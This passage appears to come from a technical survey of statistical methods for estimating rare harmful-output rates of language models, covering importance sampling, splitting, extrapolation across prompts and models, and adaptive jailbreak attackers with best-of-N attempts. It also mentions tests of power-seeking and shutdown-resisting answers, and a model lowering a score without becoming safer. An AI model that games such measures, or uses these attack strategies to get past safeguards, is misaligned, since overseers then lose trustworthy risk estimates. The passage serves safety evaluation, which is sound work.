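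Suppose 1,000 responses have started, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first checkpoint, 990 look like refusals and 10 seem to be complying. The method generates 500 continuations from each group. The refusals share a total weight of 0.99, and the complying continuations share 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If 5 of the complying continuations and none of the refusals end in a violation, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary responses would contain 0.1 violations on average.

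The estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses, because copying and dropping never change a group's expected contribution. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. Copies share their opening words, so they aren't independent. In the example, all 500 complying responses come from 10 originals, and that 10 would typically vary by about three by chance. The relative error is therefore at least 30%, even if everything after the checkpoint is known perfectly.

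Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method grouped early fragments by the model's activations and later ones by a harmfulness score. They compared it with Angell and colleagues' steering and with the approach in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to predict from a partial response how the finished one will turn out. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, the best versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates that averaged within 1% to 4% of this rate over 40 runs. The other two methods' estimates were 10% and 35% too high.

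Those differences are uncertain because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives it a relative error of about 28%. Individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself. The evidence is clearer that the best version needed about half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses at random instead, the method was less efficient than plain Monte Carlo, and 91% of runs found no toxic story.

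Splitting can also work on prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to look for prompts that made models write far too much or repeat themselves. At each step, their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, makes small changes to them, and raises the threshold. If three steps each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the resulting samples exceed the final threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000.

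This method needs only the text of the responses, and Eshra and colleagues used it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 responses per estimate. But it uses a separate language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, and choosing a different language model changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, because a yes-or-no judge provides no intermediate steps.

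### Markov chain sampling

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a response at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured extreme scores. They ran this with several versions of the rule, which favoured extreme scores more or less strongly, and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

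Researchers estimated how often a model trained on simple children's stories wrote text that was very hard to read, using a method in which each response resembles the one before. With about 400 million generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. Because successive responses were similar, the researchers discarded the first 10% of every run and removed results that disagreed too much between runs. Even so, doubling the length of the runs changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full size, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

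The method can also get stuck if no series of small changes leads from ordinary responses to a violation. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events with known probabilities, it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### What access do these methods need?

A developer can use any of these methods on its own model, but outside testers often receive only finished responses.

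| Method | What it samples | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Prompts | Parameters, to calculate gradients |
| Angell and colleagues, steering | Responses | Parameters and word probabilities |
| Yang and colleagues, retraining | Responses | Parameters and word probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues, splitting | Responses | Ability to continue a partial response, and activations for the best results |
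| Dorman and colleagues, Markov chain | Responses | Ability to continue a partial response |
| Eshra and colleagues, splitting | Prompts | Finished responses only |

Importance sampling is also harder with reasoning models, because they may write thousands of words before answering, and each word adds another ratio to the weight. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to such models and to conversations with several turns, but they did not test it on either.

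### When the proposal model misses a kind of violation

Suppose a model can break a rule in two ways. In 1 response per 100,000 it complies immediately, and in 4 per 100,000 it first refuses and then gives the forbidden information. The true failure probability is 5 in 100,000. A proposal model steered away from refusing complies immediately in half of its responses, but refuses and then complies in only one response per million.

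In 1,000 responses from the proposal model, about 500 comply immediately, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a reported relative error of 3%. The true rate is five times higher, far outside the 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.06 per 100,000.

In 99.9% of tests, no response refuses and then complies, so the estimate is too low. In the remaining 0.1%, one response does. Its weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 4%, or 800 times the true probability. The method is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate. If the proposal model could never refuse and then comply, even the average estimate over many tests would be too low.

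Liu and colleagues measured a similar failure when they built proposal models for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The lower threshold included milder stories that the proposal models rarely wrote. The true rate at that threshold was 28.9 per 100,000, but the two methods that used proposal models gave 11.3 and 12.1, about 60% too low. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2%, because their samples still represented the original model. Building new proposal models would probably have removed much of the error, but only because the team knew what had changed.

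The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size of the violations, which falls when a few large weights dominate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example it is about 500, the best possible result, because all the observed weights are equal. Yang and colleagues likewise treat it as a check on the observed weights only. A second check is whether the weights of all responses, including those that aren't violations, average about 1. This can reveal a proposal model that misses a large part of the original model's behaviour, but in the example the missing part would change the average by only 0.00004.

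Ordinary responses from the original model are a better check. If the developer samples 75,000 of them, there is a 95% chance that at least one refuses and then complies. That is practical here, but for a failure with a probability of 1 in a billion, the same check would take 3 billion responses. Comparing estimates from several proposal models built in different ways, such as by steering, retraining and special instructions, can also help. If the estimates differ by more than their reported errors, at least one is probably missing some violations, and the highest is usually the safest to use. But all the models may miss the same kind of violation.

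The judge's mistakes can also make the estimate too high. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, so it counts false flags as failures. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by choosing failures that a program could identify exactly. For broader rules, people can read the flagged responses with the largest weights, since those contribute most to the estimate.

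### Guaranteed lower bounds

Importance sampling can support a lower limit on a failure probability more easily than an upper limit. An unbiased estimate that is never negative reaches at least 20 times the true value in at most 5% of tests, because otherwise its average would exceed the true value. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence limit, however poor the proposal model is. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because the estimate can be far too low in almost every test.

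In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response without relying on chance. They treat the possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every word. The model supplies the probability of each branch, so multiplying along a path gives the exact probability that a response opens with those words. Their search extends the openings that are likely and similar to known harmful responses. Whenever the judge labels an opening harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending that opening.

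If the search finds two different harmful openings with probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million, the probability of a harmful response is at least 1.5 in a million. More searching can only raise this lower bound. The bound is still valid if the search is poor, though less useful.

The guarantee assumes that a response with a harmful opening remains harmful whatever follows. This assumption is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but not for a false statement that the model might correct in the next sentence. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right, requires access to the model's word probabilities, and covers only one prompt with fixed sampling settings.

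In tests limited to 1,000 generated tokens, Nazeri and colleagues often found a lower bound above zero on the probability of a violation, even when ordinary sampling found none. For a question about committing a crime, the best lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B was 1.3 in a million. The upper bound still came from the Clopper–Pearson method and was 10%, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 35 ordinary responses. More searching could raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound would take more responses without violations from the original model.

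## Can failures never seen in testing be predicted by extrapolation?

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce some violations before they can estimate a rate. Extrapolation instead measures a trend where data are plentiful and extends it to where there are none. Researchers have extrapolated across prompts, predicting the worst prompt among 90,000 from a test of 1,000, and across models, predicting how often a safe model fails from how often a less safe version does. Most published forecasts were close enough to be useful, but they all depend on a straight-line trend continuing beyond the data. When the rarest failures have a different cause from the common ones, the estimate tends to be too low.

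### Extending a line to more prompts

Jones and colleagues start from the per-prompt failure probability, $p(x)$, because it shows how close a prompt comes to causing a failure. A prompt that fails 1 time in 1,000 and a prompt that fails 1 time in a billion will both look safe in a single try, but the first is much closer to failing. They convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

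The score rises with the probability, from −2.0 at a probability of 0.06% to −0.5 at 19% and 0 at 37%. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%, so a forecast of the score never implies a probability above 100%.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of all prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

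$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The developer scores every test prompt, takes the ten highest scores and fits the line to them by least squares. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks roughly the level that 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth-highest marks the level for 1 in 100. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

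Suppose the fitted line is $\ln S = -4.6\psi - 13.8$. The forecast score is −1.5 for the worst of 1,000 prompts, and it rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of 1.1% for the worst of 1,000 prompts, 6.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 19% for the worst of 100,000. So when the worst prompt in a test fails about once in 90 tries, the line predicts that a set 100 times larger will contain a prompt that fails about once in five tries. It also predicts that about 1 prompt in 5 million fails more than half the time.

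The method can work from a test with no failures if the developer can calculate $p(x)$ directly. Jones and colleagues did this for most of their forecasts by measuring the probability of one exact sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas. If the developer has to estimate $p(x)$ by sampling responses, some failures must occur, because a prompt with none has no usable score. When Jones and colleagues used sampling, they drew 100 responses per prompt and increased this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failure. With sampling, the method uses prompts that fail occasionally to predict prompts that fail often.

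### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used them to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

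The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt probability in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a log-normal baseline were too low in 72%. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it depends mostly on ordinary prompts. Among the longest forecasts from larger tests, which extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

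The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. For the average to be that large, the inaccurate 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average, even if the accurate 72% were all wrong by a full factor of ten.

Much of this is because the probabilities were so small. An error of 0.1 in the score changes a probability of 10% to about 8%, but it changes a probability of $10^{-20}$ by a factor of more than 100. Exact sentences are often extremely unlikely, so small errors in the line became huge errors in the probability. These errors would have mattered little in practice, since a developer has no reason to distinguish $10^{-20}$ from $10^{-22}$.

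In a smaller experiment with more realistic failures, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a response as a failure if it contained a keyword from the instructions. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. The method correctly predicted that a later prompt would fail more than half the time in 75% of the cases where this happened after every test prompt had failed less than half the time.

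The team also forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability would exceed a threshold that few or no test prompts had reached. The average error of these forecasts was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. This is the strongest evidence that the highest scores contain information the average prompt does not.

Ordinary instructions can also lead to bad choices, so the team wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when the team averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

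Angell and colleagues made a similar prediction with the failure probabilities they had estimated by steering. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the prediction was close. This task was much easier, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets.

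### What extreme value theory justifies

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, such as record floods. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain, its central result resembles the central limit theorem. For most familiar distributions, the values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a single family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution:

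$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets the shape. If $\gamma$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme values are more common than a straight line on the logarithmic plot would predict. If $\gamma$ is negative, the values have an upper limit. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$, whose logarithm is a straight line.

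So the theory supports extrapolating the highest scores with some curve from this family, but Jones and colleagues' line is only the case where $\gamma$ is zero. They chose it partly by analogy with language model training, where error falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as computation increases. That analogy is a reason to try the line, but whether to trust it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

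The table shows how much the shape matters. All three curves agree at 1 prompt in 100 and have the same $\sigma$.

| Share of prompts above this level | Straight line ($\gamma = 0$) | Heavy tail ($\gamma = 0.2$) | Limited tail ($\gamma = -0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.6% | 24% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | 75% | 4% |
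| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 98% | 5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts covers only the first two rows, where the curves are still close together. An estimate of $\gamma$ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, so it could not reliably distinguish the three curves. Using more scores makes the estimate more precise but includes less extreme prompts, for which the formula may not hold.

The theory also doesn't determine how far into the tail the approximation becomes accurate. Engelke and colleagues point out that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee about them needs an extra assumption.

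### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecast on other models and on real prompts. It measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using 85,601 English messages from WildChat that the dataset marks as toxic. The eleven models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

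With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at one or more of the larger set sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. The test sets were less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and choosing the worst size makes the errors look larger than usual. Even so, the results differ from another team's, in which the same method's forecasts were too high in two-thirds of tests.

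Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The first is the random selection of test prompts. With ten scores, this tends to make the forecast slightly too high even if the true line is straight, which may explain part of the upward bias in Jones and colleagues' results. The second, curvature of the tail, can push the forecast in either direction, as the table of shapes shows. The third, a rare kind of prompt missing from the test, makes the forecast too low.

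Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a new jailbreak that works half the time, and that all other prompts follow the straight line in the first example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of not including the jailbreak, so a line fitted to the test results will usually describe only the other prompts. It predicts a worst failure probability of about 18% among 90,000 prompts. But that many prompts will almost certainly include the jailbreak, so the true worst failure probability will be at least 50%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of the ordinary prompts contain no information about the jailbreak.

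A larger test doesn't always improve the forecast. In another experiment on flagged WildChat messages, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest score among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. They used a score for offensive first words from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. On average, the forecast was too low when based on 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The scores appeared to approach an upper limit deeper in the tail, while the forecast line kept rising.

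Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow a line. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large one, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the small set to the large one. In a version designed to alter the model as little as possible, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new sets of toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets.

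An earlier version of the training made the forecasts more accurate, but the models' replies to ordinary questions collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by failing later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

### From a less safe model to a safer one

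A developer usually has a less safe version of a model, such as an earlier one from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri create a series of models between such a version and the model they want to test. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the numbers a language model assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. At every word, the method runs both models and blends their logits:

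$$\ell_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}$$

The blend ranges from the less safe model at $\alpha = 0$ to the original at $\alpha = 1$. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. They measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fit a line and extend it to $\alpha = 1$.

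For example, suppose the blended model gives a forbidden answer 20% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 2% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.2, the estimate for the original model, two steps further on at $\alpha = 1$, is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A few hundred responses at each blended point would be enough to see the trend, but the same number from the original model would probably contain no failures.

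Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small model with public weights, and on a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They began with 200 harmful requests and kept those that Qwen refused all 100 times. They then sampled 100,000 responses per request to separate the requests it answered at least once from those it never answered. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses.

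The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the answered group receives a higher estimate than one from the other group. It would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result therefore shows that the method can help a developer find the riskiest prompts, but not that an estimate of 1 in 5,000 is close to the true rate.

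The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but a tuned version of importance sampling might have done better. Pernice and Aranguri drew its samples directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep a proposal model close to the original.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues provide the missing test of accuracy. Their method, called Amplify, Locate, Estimate, compares versions of a model from before and after safety fine-tuning and estimates the failure rate of each. It is useful when even the earlier version fails too rarely to measure, as in their example of code that checks secret tokens.

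To amplify the failure, they reverse the change that fine-tuning made and continue past the earlier model. Let $p_M$ be the earlier model's probability for a next word $u$ after the text so far, $h$, and let $p_N$ be the fine-tuned model's. The amplified probability is

$$\ln p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \ln p_M(u \mid h) + \alpha\,[\ln p_M(u \mid h) - \ln p_N(u \mid h)] - \ln Z_\alpha(h)$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values exaggerate whatever fine-tuning removed, so if it made a failure rarer, the failure should become more common as $\alpha$ rises.

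Reichherzer and colleagues next look for the best level of amplification. Failures are still rare if the level is too low, but if it is too high, nearly every response fails and the rate can't rise any further. Finding the right level by trial would require a judge to label responses at many levels, so they use a measure that needs no labels. At each level, they draw 50 or 128 responses and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the earlier model's.

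The divergence can stand in for the failure rate because a rare failure requires a large change to become common. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, and one is a failure with probability $q$. A version that always fails diverges from this model by exactly $-\ln q$, or about 9.2 if $q$ is 1 in 10,000. Real models have many possible responses, so the team uses this relation only to find where the failure rate is probably rising at a steady pace, not to estimate the rate itself. It then takes the highest amplification in that range.

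The last step is to estimate the rate and its slope from one batch of responses at the chosen level, which a judge labels. Pernice and Aranguri need several levels to find a slope. Reichherzer and colleagues instead use the word probabilities of the failures in the batch, which show how much more likely each failing response would become if $\alpha$ rose slightly. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing responses, so its relative growth is the average of theirs:

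$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\;y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

With failure rate $\hat P_*$ and slope $\hat s$ at level $\alpha_*$, the estimate at any lower level $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s}$$

In the secret-token example, the method set $\alpha_*$ to 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 11,000 for the earlier model and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned one. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the fine-tuned model's estimate by a factor of 1.7, because that model lies 5.5 units from $\alpha_*$.

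Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 labelled responses, plus a few thousand unlabelled ones for the search. The researchers also fitted a line to four levels of amplification, as Logit Path Extrapolation does, using the same total number of labels. For the 32 estimates that both methods could make, the typical error was a factor of 2.1 with the four-level line and 1.35 with the single batch.

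These are good results for such small samples, but all of them come from short pieces of code written by fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. The team also compared estimates only where direct sampling had found at least five failures, so the method's accuracy is unknown for failures that direct sampling can't find.

### When a line across models bends

Both teams report that they observed the logarithm of the failure rate following a straight line, but the mathematics doesn't require it to. Blending or amplifying changes the relative odds of any two next words at a steady pace, but a failure rate is a sum over many different responses, each with its own slope.

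Suppose the blended model in the earlier example also has a second way to fail, which safety training doesn't affect and which occurs in 0.1% of responses at every value of $\alpha$. The measured rates would be 20.1% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 2.1% at $\alpha = 0.6$, almost the same as before, and extrapolating the line would still give about 0.02% for the original model. The true rate would be 0.12%, five times higher. The second kind of failure would make up most of the failures in the model that users receive, but too few of those at the tested values of $\alpha$ for the developer to notice it.

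Something like this probably caused the largest underestimate in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests. They had trained a model to load data files with a safe command, and estimated how often the fine-tuned version still failed a security test. The estimate was about eight times too low. All eight failures in the direct count came from programs that did use the safe command but didn't handle the resulting error as the test required. Training had targeted the choice of command, so reversing it mostly amplified a different failure. (These eight programs may not have been dangerous, but the test counted them as failures.)

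Measuring too close to 100% causes the opposite error. The failure rate levels off there, so extending the flattened slope gives too high an estimate. In one case, 698 of 1,024 amplified responses failed, and the line would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71. The method now gives no estimate if more than half the batch fails, although the team added this rule when they already had the direct counts for that case.

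The choice of level matters even below that limit. When Reichherzer and colleagues raised $\alpha$ by 1 from the chosen level, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three, compared with 29 of the 31 available estimates when they lowered it by 2. Setting $\alpha$ somewhat too low is therefore much safer than setting it too high, even though fewer failures appear.

They also show that, apart from chance, the error in the logarithm of the rate is at most $C\Delta^2/2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the measured level to the target and $C$ is the greatest curvature between them. Over a distance of 5.5, a curvature of 0.1 could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5. Doubling the distance would quadruple the limit on the error in the logarithm, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than 400. The batch can show the curvature at the measured level, but not between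 there and the target.

### Which errors are dangerous, and how far does the evidence reach?

Underestimates are again more dangerous than overestimates, though Parulekar and Liu note that overestimates can misdirect auditors' effort. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, but they were still too low 34% of the time, while a 95% upper confidence limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Schwarzer and Niekum add that a tendency to overestimate is not a dependable safety margin, because its size changes with the model and the test.

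The table shows how far researchers have checked each kind of extrapolation.

| Forecast | Measured on | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts |
| Jones and colleagues, chance of any failure | 1,000 prompts | Up to 500,000 prompts, drawn with repeats from 100,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Blended models that fail less than half the time | Ranking of prompts, using 100,000 responses to each |
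| Reichherzer and colleagues | Amplified models that fail at most half the time | Direct counts, down to a few failures in 100,000 |

The longest forecasts of the worst prompt covered 900 times as many prompts as the test. A developer who tested a million prompts would have to extrapolate about 2,600-fold to cover one day of ChatGPT's published volume, and almost a million-fold to cover a year. Jones and colleagues argue that such forecasts need only slightly more extrapolation, because distance grows slowly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a million-fold forecast is only twice as long as a 900-fold one. Their results offer some support, since the average error of forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts was no larger at 90,000 prompts than at 10,000. But each added factor of ten increases the risk that the curve will bend or a new kind of prompt will appear.

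The two forms of extrapolation also estimate different things, and neither has yet produced a violation rate for real use. Jones and colleagues predict the worst of many prompts written by a model. The experiments with less safe models estimate failure probabilities for a fixed list of requests or coding tasks. Pernice and Aranguri suggest, but haven't tried, applying their method to a whole test procedure instead of one prompt. Such a procedure could include a random sample of real conversations.

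Rough forecasts can still help with decisions that don't depend on an exact rate. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two models should write attack prompts under a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the choice changed the worst failure probability by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

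A developer can also check the line before relying on it. With a million scored prompts, they can fit the line to a random 1,000 and see how well it predicts the highest scores among the rest. Refitting it to the 50 highest scores instead of the top ten can reveal curvature, because the line should change little if the tail is straight. For a less safe model, the developer can measure the failure rate again with less amplification and compare it with the prediction. None of these checks can detect a kind of prompt that is missing from the whole test.

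## What does an estimate mean when users try to cause failures?

The estimates so far treat each prompt as a random draw from a fixed mix of conversations. But someone trying to cause a violation can change the request after a refusal and try again, so each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers. The violation rate then depends on the attackers and their effort as well as on the model. A developer can still estimate it, but only for a stated kind of attacker and a stated number of attempts.

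### Why random sampling loses its guarantee

An upper confidence limit depends on every draw having the same chance of ending in a violation, whatever the earlier draws produced. An adaptive user breaks this condition by using earlier responses to choose a prompt that is more likely to cause a violation.

Suppose a model breaks a rule only when a prompt has one exact combination of 20 yes-or-no features. A random prompt has that combination 1 time in $2^{20}$, or about 1 in a million, so a test of a million random prompts has a 39% chance of missing it. But if a user changes one feature at a time and can tell from each response whether the change brought the prompt closer to that combination, they will find it in about 20 attempts. The model's failure probability on each prompt is the same in both cases.

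Attackers adapt to the model they are talking to. Replaying real conversations doesn't capture this, because attackers wrote those messages in reply to the old model, and forecasts of the worst prompt assume that attackers do not adapt.

Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which an analyst reuses one data set and chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method for which the required sample size grows with the square root of the number of questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) lets the analyst consult a held-out set only through an algorithm that prevents overfitting. These methods could help a developer who keeps adjusting a model against one test set, but they don't restrain an attacker, who is learning about the model itself rather than a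 sample.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the judge, the sampling and the assumed attacker, as well as on the model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that rewording the instructions for automated testers changed both the attacks they generated and the harms they found.

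### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose a forbidden request succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, a user who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of causing at least one. To keep that chance below 5% for a user who makes 10,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 195,000.

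This calculation needs the rate for that particular request, because an average over many requests could come from a few that always succeed and many that never do.

Published success rates can also hide the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. A request that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

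*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter definition and counts a request as successful only if every attempt succeeds. For a request that works half the time, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. Counting a single success suits a user who needs only one forbidden answer, while requiring all ten shows whether an attack is reliable.

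### Predicting success after more attempts

The chance that every attempt at a single request fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a set of requests, the share that has never succeeded usually shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this slower decline follows a power law if enough requests have success probabilities very close to zero, distributed in a particular way. Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the unsuccessful share by the same factor. The pattern appeared for several leading models on 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no group of very hard requests.

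Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They make $n$ attempts at every request and fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities. If $F_n$ is the share of requests with no success after $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

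$$F_N\approx F_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted parameter $\alpha$ depends on how many requests are very hard. The success rate after 100 attempts is not enough by itself, because 60% of requests have succeeded by then in all three cases in the table.

| Assumption about the requests | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 99.99% | practically 100% |
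| Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.3$ | 80% | 90% |
| The remaining 40% can never succeed | 60% | 60% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. The simpler method sets the chance of success to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts.

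SABER's largest error was 6 percentage points, and nine of its 12 forecasts were too low. The true success rates were all between 72% and 100%, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for rare violations. The formula also predicts that every request will eventually succeed, which would be wrong if some never do. And it assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from refusals could succeed sooner than predicted.

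Still, the experiment shows that a success rate for one attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who tested each request only once would have misjudged which method works better for an attacker who keeps trying.

### A few attackers in ordinary traffic

Let $h$ be the share of messages that come from attackers, $p_a$ the violation rate on those messages and $p_o$ the rate on all others. The overall violation rate is

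$$p=(1-h)\,p_o+h\,p_a$$

Suppose a service has 100 million users who each send 26 messages a week, and 1 in 10 million of those messages leads to a violation. That is about 260 violations a week. Another 100 people each make 1,000 attempts a week to cause a violation and succeed 1 time in 100. These 100 people cause 1,000 violations a week, or 79% of the total, although they are about one in a million users. If they automate their attempts and make 10,000 each per week, their share rises to 97%.

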